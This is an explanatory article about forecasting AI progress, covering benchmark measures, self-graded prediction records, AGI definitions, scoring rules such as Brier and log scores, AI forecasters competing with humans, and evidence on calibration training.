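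METR, a research group, measures AI systems by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time. Costa compared the seven systems that have results on both version 1.0 of this measure and its replacement, version 1.1. When the time horizon doubled on the old version, it typically grew about 2.3-fold on the new one, so two models eight times apart on version 1.0 would be about twelve times apart on version 1.1. Someone who extended the old trend and was scored on the new version could therefore look too cautious for reasons unrelated to AI progress. With only seven systems, the true growth for each doubling could be anywhere from just over 2-fold to about 2.6-fold.

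Costa also compared six systems' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentage points, the gaps between models were about 31% wider on MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, the gaps were about the same on both exams. Six systems are too few to show which scale is better, and the exams differ in content as well as difficulty. A forecaster would do better to name one exam than to rely on converting scores between them.

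The other main finding is that most of the evidence comes from one source. METR's version 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. The data include 16 sources, but Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources of equal size. (This figure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each source's share.) If METR's tasks favoured one kind of model, most of the results would have the same bias.

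This share probably overstates how much AI forecasting in general depends on METR. Costa chose the systems for a planned comparison of computing power and capability that uses METR's time horizons as a main measure of the latter, and warns that the percentages describe only this sample. Still, anyone with ten questions that all rely on METR's results should add some that rely on other sources.

### Grading one's own forecasts

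Some forecasters settle their own questions. The State of AI Report publishes about ten forecasts a year and grades them in the next edition, with a short reason for each verdict. Of its 69 forecasts, 33 were hits and 13 were partial hits, which gives a score of 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit. The choice of scoring method matters more in a single year. The ten forecasts from the 2025 edition had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so they score 20% by the first method and 45% by the second.

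State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives reasons for its grades of past forecasts, so readers can check them, and some look generous. One forecast was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The scorecard counts it as a hit because an earlier song had "already" done so and another had reached number 27 in Germany. It also counts as a hit a forecast that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, though the model it cites scored 89.53%. Yet a forecast of at least five new quantum start-ups got only a partial hit when the authors found about four.

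They have sometimes graded too early. In October, they gave a partial hit to the forecast that opposition to data centres would sway some of the November 2026 elections. They also gave a partial hit to a forecast about an investigation into a generative AI company during the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." They say they never edit a forecast after publishing it, but according to the scorecard, they broadened a forecast about acquiring a chip company to include building one in the 2024 edition, and graded it a hit.

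The forecasters did not settle every doubtful case in their own favour. They gave only a partial hit to a forecast that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with a company working on general AI, because Nvidia had invested in several. Downgrading the song and image-recognition forecasts to misses would lower the strict hit rate only from 48% to 45%. Self-grading seems to have done limited harm to this record, partly because most forecasts named an event that outsiders could look up.

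### "AGI 2027"

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the latest edition, came out in October 2026 with nine new forecasts. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Another reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It does not define AGI (artificial general intelligence).

In the Korean commentary *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) rates how hard each of the nine forecasts will be to grade. The Visa and Mastercard forecast is easy because card companies publish their rules. A forecast that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research is hard because someone has to decide what counts as beating it. Lee considers "AGI 2027" impossible to grade because a year later one person could say that AGI has arrived and another that it is far off, and neither could prove the other wrong.

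The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters used a much fuller definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

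Nobody is likely to test a system in every occupation, so LEAP's question is when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

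A panel vote is better than letting the forecaster decide the outcome, because the panel can rule against them. But the result depends on the panellists' opinions as well as on AI progress. Panellists might be slow to accept that a system qualifies, or might gradually lower their standards, and the forecaster has to allow for both.

A forecaster who is torn between two definitions of AGI can give a probability for each, and both can then be scored. Lee also considers a defence of leaving the term undefined in "AGI 2027", which is that a strict definition pushes the date back and a loose one may mean that AGI is already here, so giving no definition could be more honest. The option of scoring both forecasts makes this defence unconvincing.

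### Precision and importance

Sempere writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that forecasting works best with clear definitions, but that the most interesting things about AI are vague. One colleague knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". Forecasters can leave such a term loose and talk about slightly different things, or spend a great deal of effort making it precise.

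Even a technical quantity can be ambiguous. How much computation a dollar buys depends on whether the calculations use 8, 16 or 64 bits of precision, and on whether multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as one operation or two. The amount spent is also unclear if a chipmaker invests a billion dollars in a start-up that spends the money on the chipmaker's own chips.

Sempere's group once defined a "leading lab" as one that had, in the previous two years, trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest training run up to that point. Sempere worried that the data needed to apply this definition might not be available in future, and that now looks like a real problem. In Costa's sample, 19 of the 27 closed systems have no public estimate of training computation, including every closed system from 2026.

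Precise questions can also miss what people need to know. Sempere gives examples from a Metaculus tournament, such as how many language processing papers would appear online in a decade. It would be more useful to know whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, but Sempere admits this might make a worse forecasting question. And some of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, may not be settled until it is too late to use the answer.

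### Whether a bundle can replace a vague concept

One way to handle a vague idea is to ask several precise questions that each capture part of it, then combine the answers into an index. Sempere credits this approach to a report by the think tank CSET and thinks it helps, though it costs more and forecasters can find very similar questions dull.

Bundling questions works fairly well for the claim that AI will soon do most programming. A bundle could cover whether AI agents start more than half of pull requests on GitHub, whether programmers say that AI writes more than half of their code, and whether AI makes programmers at least twice as productive. If the first two happen and the third doesn't, people who disagree about what "programming" means can still agree on all three results, which is better than arguing over the original claim.

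Combining the questions into a single number is difficult because the result depends on how they are weighted. With equal weights, the bundle scores 67%. If productivity gets half the weight and the other two questions a quarter each, it scores 50%, and the claim no longer passes a test of "more than half". A group can agree on the weights in advance, but its members would then just have the same argument about the concept earlier.

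A bundle may also leave out most of what makes a concept important. The LEAP experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, twenty years before their median date for AGI. They evidently thought AGI would require much more than completing such tasks. More questions about software tasks would not cover the difference, although questions about other occupations and about costs might. It is hard to know which questions would make up a bundle for "disempowering humanity", which Sempere considers too ambiguous even for this approach.

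Forecasters can check whether a precise question is worth including by writing down how much each answer would change their forecast. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, on the LEAP definition, and the question is whether AI agents will pass some test next year. If a pass would raise their forecast to 45% and a failure would lower it to 20%, the question is well worth including. If they would move only to 31% after a pass and 29% after a failure, the question may be easy to settle, but they will learn almost nothing about AGI from the answer.

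## How a forecast becomes a score

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that an AI system will score above 90% on some benchmark by the end of the year. Once the question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a single number. One such rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if a system passes the threshold and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does.

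The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that the average Brier score over many questions can range from 0, for perfect forecasts, to 1, for a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong.

### Why counting hits doesn't work

A simpler score would count a hit whenever someone put more than half the probability on what happened, but it would give a forecaster who believes 70% no reason to say 70%, because 51% or 100% would score just as well. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds imagine someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. That person would have a perfect hit rate but a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

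Another idea is to award points equal to the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. This is worse because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six, which has about a 17% chance. Someone who forecasts 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while someone who forecasts 5% earns 0.80.

A proper scoring rule is one under which people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is:

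> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on the number the forecaster states. The other term, (q − p)², is zero if the stated probability q equals the believed probability p and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected score. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by stating 70%, 0.25 by stating 90% and 0.30 by stating 100%. This applies to the average score, and a contest that pays only the winner can still make it worthwhile to gamble.

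Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas and colleagues proposed the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, written as a percentage. Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. They wrote that the index is also strictly proper, but a reader correctly questioned this. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58% by forecasting 70%, but 70% by forecasting 100%. The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears over many independent questions, so the index is a good way to report a long record but a bad way to reward a single forecast.

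### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The 70% benchmark forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if a system passes the threshold and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if none does. Scores closer to zero are better. The log score is also proper, but it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. When the event doesn't happen, the same move worsens the Brier score only from 0.98 to 0.998.

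The choice of scoring rule can decide which forecaster ranks higher. Mara, from the earlier example, gave 50% on all twenty questions. Tom gave 95% on ten and 5% on the other ten, and four of his forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The table also shows how Tom would have scored if he had leaned the same way on each question but with less or more confidence.

| Forecasts | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
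|---|---|---|
| Mara, always 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Tom, 95% or 5% | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| Tom, if he had said 80% or 20% | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Tom, if he had said 99% or 1% | 0.20 | −0.93 |

Tom is right on sixteen of twenty forecasts in all three versions. Both rules give the best score to the 80% version, which matches how often he was right. The 99% version scores better than Mara on the Brier rule but much worse on the log rule.

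Metaculus uses log scores because it wants accurate forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. This makes sense for a platform with questions about AI disasters, where probabilities of 1% and 0.1% may justify different policies. But one careless entry can ruin a year's record. A wrong answer given with complete certainty would score minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. For a team with fifteen questions, the Brier score is probably better, since someone is bound to misread the criteria eventually.

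Log scores are negative on yes/no questions, which many people find confusing. Metaculus therefore publishes a rescaled version called the Baseline score, equal to 100 × (log₂ p + 1), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0, and a perfect forecast would score 100. The 70% benchmark forecast scores +49 if the question resolves yes and −74 if it resolves no.

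### Scoring a numerical forecast

If the numerical GitHub forecast (median 61%, 90% range 44% to 78%) is bell-shaped, it implies a probability for every yes/no question of the form "Will the share be at or below this level?" Suppose the share turns out to be 55%. Five of those questions would score as follows:

| Level | Probability that the share is at or below it | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
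| 40% | 2% | no | 0.00 |
| 50% | 14% | no | 0.02 |
| 60% | 46% | yes | 0.29 |
| 70% | 81% | yes | 0.04 |
| 80% | 97% | yes | 0.00 |

The average is 0.07. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the same average taken over every level in the question's range. From 0% to 100% it is about 0.04, because the forecast is almost certainly right about levels far from the middle. Someone who had answered "61%" with no spread would have scored 0.06, so including some uncertainty gave a better (lower) score.

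The range of allowed answers affects the score. If the question had allowed only answers from 30% to 90%, the same forecast would have scored about 0.06 instead of 0.04, so it is risky to compare CRPS figures from questions with different ranges, or to compare them with Brier scores.

For its rankings, Metaculus uses the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, rather than CRPS. This gives no credit for being close. Suppose the true value is 55%, and one person expected about 60% and another about 90%. If their curves are equally low at 55%, they get the same score, whereas CRPS would favour the person who expected 60%. Many users found this counterintuitive, but when Metaculus surveyed them about the two approaches, opinion was fairly evenly split, and it kept the logarithmic score.

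### Forecasts that change over time

When people revise a forecast, the usual solution is to weight each version by how long it stood, as Metaculus did in an analysis of its AI questions. Suppose the GitHub question is open for ten months. A forecaster says 60% for four months, 85% for the next five and 98% for the last one, and the event happens. The three Brier scores are 0.16, 0.0225 and 0.0004, so the time-weighted average is:

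> (4 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.0225 + 1 × 0.0004) / 10 ≈ 0.075

Most of that comes from the first four months, when the forecaster was least sure.

A question with a deadline, such as "Will the company release this model by the end of the year?", can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only at the end. If the average score covered only the days before the question resolved, forecasters could start near 100% and drop to their real estimate later. An early release would then earn them a nearly perfect score, and without one, their inflated forecasts would count for only a small part of the year's average.

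Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calculates how much a forecaster could gain by exaggerating the chance of an early event if scores were averaged only until the question resolved. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening this week and, if it doesn't, a 5% chance of happening at the very end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards, which has an expected score of 36 Baseline points. Forecasting 99% this week and 5% afterwards raises the expected score to 68. Metaculus removes this advantage by averaging over the whole scheduled period and counting the time after resolution as zero. The honest forecast then has an expected score of 56 points, and the exaggerated one 48.

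On Metaculus, someone who gives 99% to an event that happens in the first week of the year gets about 2 points, even though the forecast was excellent. So a score may be low only because the question ended early.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Average Brier scores can mislead because the expected score depends partly on how often the events happen. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency b, known as the base rate, and a forecaster always states b, the error term in the formula for the expected score is zero, but the expected score is still b(1 − b). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time, 0.09 for those that happen one time in ten, and about 0.01 for those that happen one time in a hundred.

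*Brier score composition* (van Gelder, 2015) looks at seven interest-rate decisions by Australia's central bank, which left the rate unchanged in five. Someone who knows nothing about the economy except this base rate, and so forecasts a 71.4% chance of "no change" every time, scores 0.204. A score of 0.2 therefore shows little skill on those decisions, but it would show some skill on questions that are nearly coin tosses.

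Differences in question difficulty can hide differences in skill. Suppose Priya answers only questions about unlikely events, such as whether a leading AI company will go bankrupt this year. Each has a 5% chance of happening, but Priya says 20%. Carl answers questions about whether the next model will pass some threshold. Each has a 40% chance, and Carl says 40%. Priya's expected Brier score is 0.07 and Carl's is 0.24. Judged only by average score, Priya looks more than three times as good as Carl, even though his forecasts were the best possible.

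*A complaint about using average Brier scores* describes how this discouraged the writer from forecasting anything highly uncertain after their group added Fatebook to Slack. The Brier score gives people a reason to be honest on each question they answer, but no reason to answer the hard ones, which are often the most worth asking for a group interested in AI.

### Comparing people on the same question

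Relative scores address this by comparing each forecaster with others who answered the same question. According to *Introducing Fatebook*, Fatebook shows users a relative Brier score, an ordinary Brier score and a calibration chart. The simplest relative score is a person's Brier score on a question minus the average of everyone else's. If Carl scores 0.36 on a question where his colleagues average 0.45, his relative score is −0.09, which is good because lower is better. A private question that nobody else has answered can't have a relative score.

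Metaculus' version, the Peer score, uses logarithms. It is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log score of each other forecaster, multiplied by 100. For a yes/no question this equals:

> 100 × (ln p − ln g)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and g is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave to it. Suppose four people give the GitHub event 60%, 70%, 85% and 90%, and it happens. For the person who said 85%, the geometric mean of the other three forecasts is about 72%, so their Peer score is +16. The others get −30, −10 and +24. The four scores add up to zero, as Peer scores always do when everyone's forecast stands for the whole period.

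If an outcome surprises everyone, all the log scores are bad but the Peer scores still average zero, so forecasters aren't penalised just for taking on a hard question. Metaculus used to compare people with the community prediction, which is so hard to beat that most users had negative scores, and many found this demoralising.

A Peer score depends on who else is forecasting. A +16 is impressive against ten experienced forecasters but not against three colleagues who answered in a hurry. Forecasters can improve their average Peer score by choosing questions with weak competition, just as they can improve their Brier score by choosing easy questions.

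Luck can also distort rankings. When Metaculus first ranked users by average Peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then tried requiring at least 30 questions, but the new leaders had all answered only slightly more than that. The final system adds imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone has at least 40. A user who averages +30 on five questions ends up with less than +4, while one who averages +12 on sixty keeps +12.

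### Joining late and copying

Suppose someone joins the GitHub question in its last month, when the answer is almost obvious, and forecasts 98%. If the average starts from each person's first forecast, the latecomer gets a better Brier score (0.0004) than someone who forecast from the start and also ended at 98% (0.075). Metaculus avoids this by giving zero points for the time before a person's first forecast, so the latecomer gets about 10 Baseline points and the early forecaster 59.

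Copying the community prediction is harder to deal with. That prediction beats most of the people whose forecasts go into it, because their individual errors partly cancel out. In the example with four forecasters, a fifth person who knew nothing about GitHub and entered the median, 77.5%, would get a Peer score of about +3, ahead of the people who said 60% and 70%. Metaculus hides the community prediction at first and, in some tournaments, gives extra weight to the period when it is hidden. It has also considered a leaderboard that would count only each person's last forecast before the community prediction appeared.

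ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much a visible crowd forecast can help. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants can see the platform's price as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that submitting this price unchanged would earn a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index of 70.9%. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5% without the price, about the same as always answering 50%, and 68.1% with it. Nearly all their apparent skill therefore came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

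Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None clearly beat the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though the strongest AI system and a panel of "superforecasters" came close. Superforecasters are people with excellent results in earlier tournaments. Those on the panel could also see the price, and at least one wrote that it looked about right.

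Even when an AI system isn't shown the market price, it may match the crowd's forecast only because it found human forecasts in its training data or through a search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on the question and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

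### AI systems among the forecasters

Copying can't explain the results of 2026. On 5 September an AI became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a four-month contest open to people and machines. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that the work took less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. His AI beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

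A single contest involves a good deal of luck, and the paper notes that the entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the start-ups, compared such results to exhibition matches. But more careful comparisons support the same conclusion. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus gave 99 questions to ten of its Pro Forecasters and hid their answers from the competing bots. It then combined the Pros into one team and the best bots into another.

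The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros, on the same scale as the Peer score. On a yes/no question, this means the bots gave the actual outcome about 99% of the probability that the Pros gave it. In the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20, which corresponds to about 82%. The remaining gap is small enough to be chance. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so counting only the number of questions each side won would have made the Pros' lead look much larger. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still scored higher than every bot.

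In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better when they discuss and update their forecasts. The criticism is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It matters less after the Cup and after the spring tournament, where the Pros answered the same questions as the bots in the same months.

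AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on the kinds of questions used in these contests, which mostly resolve within a few months. This happened quickly; as recently as February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI might not overtake its Pros until mid-2027. AI forecasters are still largely untested on questions that take years to resolve, because good ones haven't existed for long enough.

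### What a personal score means now

Even when the community prediction is hidden, people can get a good forecast cheaply from an AI tool. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost $10,000 or more and take about a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Metaculus's new tool, Autocast, will forecast almost any question, as Metaculus's director of product demonstrated to Hanania in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

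A good score no longer shows that a person understands the subject, because they may have copied the forecast from an AI model. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, so their scores partly measure how well they use it. This hardly matters to someone who only wants reliable probabilities, and copying may be sensible for them. But someone who keeps a record to test their own view of AI will learn nothing about it from a copied forecast.

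The simplest remedy is to record three probabilities for each question: the forecaster's own before consulting a machine, the machine's, and the forecaster's final one after seeing both. The record should also name the machine and its version, because beating a weak machine is little evidence of skill. For the team of six with fifteen questions, the machine's forecasts should cost well under $100. Scoring the three forecasts separately shows whether the person beats the machine, and whether adjusting the machine's forecast makes it more or less accurate.

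Suppose the machine gives the GitHub event a 70% chance and the forecaster gives it 85%. If the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is better than the machine's by about 0.07. If it doesn't, the forecaster's score is worse by about 0.23. The forecaster scores better on average only if the true probability is above 77.5%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, where 85% is closer to the truth than 70%.

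Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year, even while doing well on other subjects. Someone who understands AI better might therefore beat an AI forecaster on questions about AI but lose to it on oil prices, so it makes sense to score AI questions separately.

However, it takes a long record to show that the advantage is real. Suppose the true probability is 80% on every question, the machine always says 70% and the forecaster always says 80%. The forecaster's Brier score will be better by 0.01 on average, but on any one question it will be either 0.05 better or 0.15 worse. The forecaster would need about 250 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. At fifteen questions a year, that would take about seventeen years.

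## What calibration feedback can and cannot teach

A calibration chart compares the probabilities a forecaster stated with how often the events happened. This feedback is more modest than finding out whether the forecaster predicts AI progress better than a machine, but it comes sooner, and few people will wait the seventeen years that comparison takes. Fatebook and Metaculus draw calibration charts automatically, and anyone with a spreadsheet can make one.

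### Reading a calibration chart

Lena, another hypothetical forecaster, has thirty resolved yes/no forecasts about AI, all at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. (Someone who uses the numbers in between can group them, for example by counting everything from 60% to 80% as about 70%.)

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% |
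| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 70% | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 90% | 8 | 6 | 75% |

Lena's chart has the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would lie on the diagonal. Lena's points rise from left to right, so she can tell likely events from unlikely ones to some extent. But they rise less steeply than the diagonal, because the events she thought unlikely happened more often than she forecast, and those she thought likely happened less often. This pattern indicates overconfidence, which she can correct by moving her forecasts towards 50%.

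An underconfident forecaster's points rise more steeply than the diagonal. For example, events given 30% might happen 10% of the time, and events given 70% might happen 90% of the time. If all the points lie below the diagonal, the forecaster's probabilities are too high. On questions about AI milestones, this usually means the forecaster expects progress too soon.

Thirty forecasts are too few to judge someone's calibration with confidence. If n independent events each have probability p, the share that happens has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 80%, that is about 13 percentage points for ten forecasts and 4 for a hundred. So a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times will often see seven or nine of the events happen, and sometimes six. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that it often takes 100 or more judgements to estimate how miscalibrated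 one person is.

Suppose the events that someone gives an 80% chance happen only 70% of the time. For that gap to equal two standard errors, they need 64 forecasts at 80%. A person who answers fifteen questions a year, five of them at 80%, would take about thirteen years to make that many.

Lena's 75% at the top of the chart is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer out of eight right nearly one time in five. She can learn a little more by combining the groups. A 10% forecast is the same as 90% confidence that the event won't happen, so she was 90% confident fifteen times and right eleven times. Including the 30% and 70% forecasts, she was on the wrong side of 50% in 8 of 26 forecasts, when her probabilities implied about 5. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 8% of the time. This hints at overconfidence and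 is a reason for Lena to say 85% where she would have said 90%, but not to drop to 75%.

### Calibration without knowledge

The Brier score can be split into parts that show how much a forecaster could gain from better calibration:

> Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + b(1 − b)

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each of those shares and b, the share of all the events that happened. Both averages give more weight to probabilities with more forecasts. Lena's score is 0.0159 − 0.0335 + 0.2489 = 0.2313. If she removed her calibration error, she would still score about 0.215. To improve further, she would have to learn more about AI, so that her high and low probabilities better separated the events that happened from those that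 didn't.

Lena may not be able to achieve even the small gain from better calibration. With thirty forecasts grouped like hers, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration error of about 0.028 by chance alone, which is higher than Lena's.

Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to show that the better calibrated of two forecasters can be less useful. Both forecasters give each of 100 eligible cardinals a probability of becoming pope. The first gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one cardinal becomes pope, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated despite knowing nothing about any of them. The second gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to everyone else, and one of the front-runners wins. The second forecaster looks worse on a calibration chart, because events given 10% happened 20% of the time and events given 0.5% never happened.

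The second forecaster gave the winner ten times the probability that the first did. The Brier score correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, but only narrowly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. The chart was bound to mislead here because at most one of the five front-runners could win. The point at 10% could therefore only land on 0% or 20%, missing the diagonal either way. The same thing happens when a question lists several AI companies and only one can have the best model.

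Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration. The Brier score can undervalue skill at predicting rare events, which they illustrate with fifty coin-toss questions and fifty about events with a 5% chance. Someone who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-toss questions scores 0.125. Someone who knows nothing about the rare events but has moderate skill on the coin-toss questions gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. A group that mainly cares about unlikely AI disasters would prefer the first forecaster.

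### Whether training and feedback help

The best-known evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how they randomly assigned some of their forecasters to about 45 minutes of training. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence. In the first year, among people working alone, it improved the average Brier score from 0.22 to 0.20 in the first week of a question and from 0.20 to 0.18 in the middle weeks. (The published figures are twice as large because they use a scale from 0 to 2.)

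Training improved both calibration and discrimination, and the benefit lasted for the eight to ten months of each tournament year. In each of the four years, trained forecasters scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones. That is a large gain for a 45-minute session, and the team of six could easily add a similar one before its January forecasts.

It is less clear that feedback helped much. Everyone in the experiment could see their own Brier score, so the comparison measures what training added to feedback. People who returned for another year, after a full season of scores, did not do significantly better than newcomers.

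In the tournament, forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made near the end. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating. Superforecasters, the top 2% from the first year, made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their advantage came largely from better discrimination.

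*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports a similar result from a later trial, in which people randomly given about 30 minutes of training became more accurate than those who read popular articles about forecasting. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations, which means the average trained forecaster was more accurate than about 71% of the untrained ones. Animated lessons worked better than static ones.

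Feedback without much instruction has a weaker record. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) argues that people learn fastest when they get an intuitive score immediately after each answer. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) tested a score designed for this purpose in two experiments with nearly 1,500 people. Participants said which of two cities had more people and how confident they were. Some learned after each answer whether they were right, and others also got the score and were told after each round whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated.

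*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that telling people about their own performance reduced their overconfidence. But this can happen because people become less confident about everything. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. When the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer, they started out overconfident and improved. On true/false questions, they started out underconfident and got worse. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without making them better at judging when they were right.

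The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* fits this explanation. Three hundred novices judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, then practised while seeing the answers of an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities, another saw near-certain ones that matched the AI's real accuracy, and a third group saw only its verdicts. When they later worked without the AI, only the group that had seen cautious probabilities was better calibrated, with about a third less calibration error. That group was no better than the others at telling the cells apart.

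A near-certain answer gives a learner almost the same information as the correct answer, and neither shows how uncertain to be. If this is what limits such feedback, people may learn some moderation by looking at a cautious AI forecast after recording their own, though this would need to be tested on real forecasts.

Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are all well calibrated, and all get clear, repeated feedback on much the same task. People who forecast AI get a few answers a year, often about benchmarks that didn't exist the year before. None of the experiments above used questions about AI progress, so we can only guess how far their gains carry over. Remembering to update should help on any subject, but starting from how often similar events have happened is harder when there are few of them.

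### A good forecaster's record on AI

In 2022, Eli Lifland, who later ran the resolution of the AI Digest survey, reviewed his first two years of serious forecasting. By then he was ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard and first on INFER, another forecasting site. His calibration chart for yes/no questions looked good. Metaculus grouped his forecasts into twenty sets and drew a range for each. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about half of these ranges should contain the stated probability, and 11 of his 20 did. Lifland thought he might be slightly underconfident.

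On numerical questions, he was overconfident. The true value fell in the part of his forecast he thought least likely more often than he predicted, so his spreads were too narrow at the edges. Combining both kinds of forecast in one chart would have partly cancelled out the two errors. The Canadian analysts had the same combination of errors before their course, which is a good reason to keep separate charts for probabilities and ranges.

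His results on AI were more ordinary. He came 15th in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and 70th of 146 in another AI contest. He and the crowd had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the MMLU exam. His calibration chart did not show this, because it combined AI with every other subject and a couple of bad misses barely change a chart built from hundreds of forecasts.

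Lifland found the causes by reviewing his reasoning. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models, and had paid too little attention to how quickly models had mastered earlier language benchmarks. He then moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. He was right to move it earlier, but an AI won gold in 2025, so his new date was still eight years too late.

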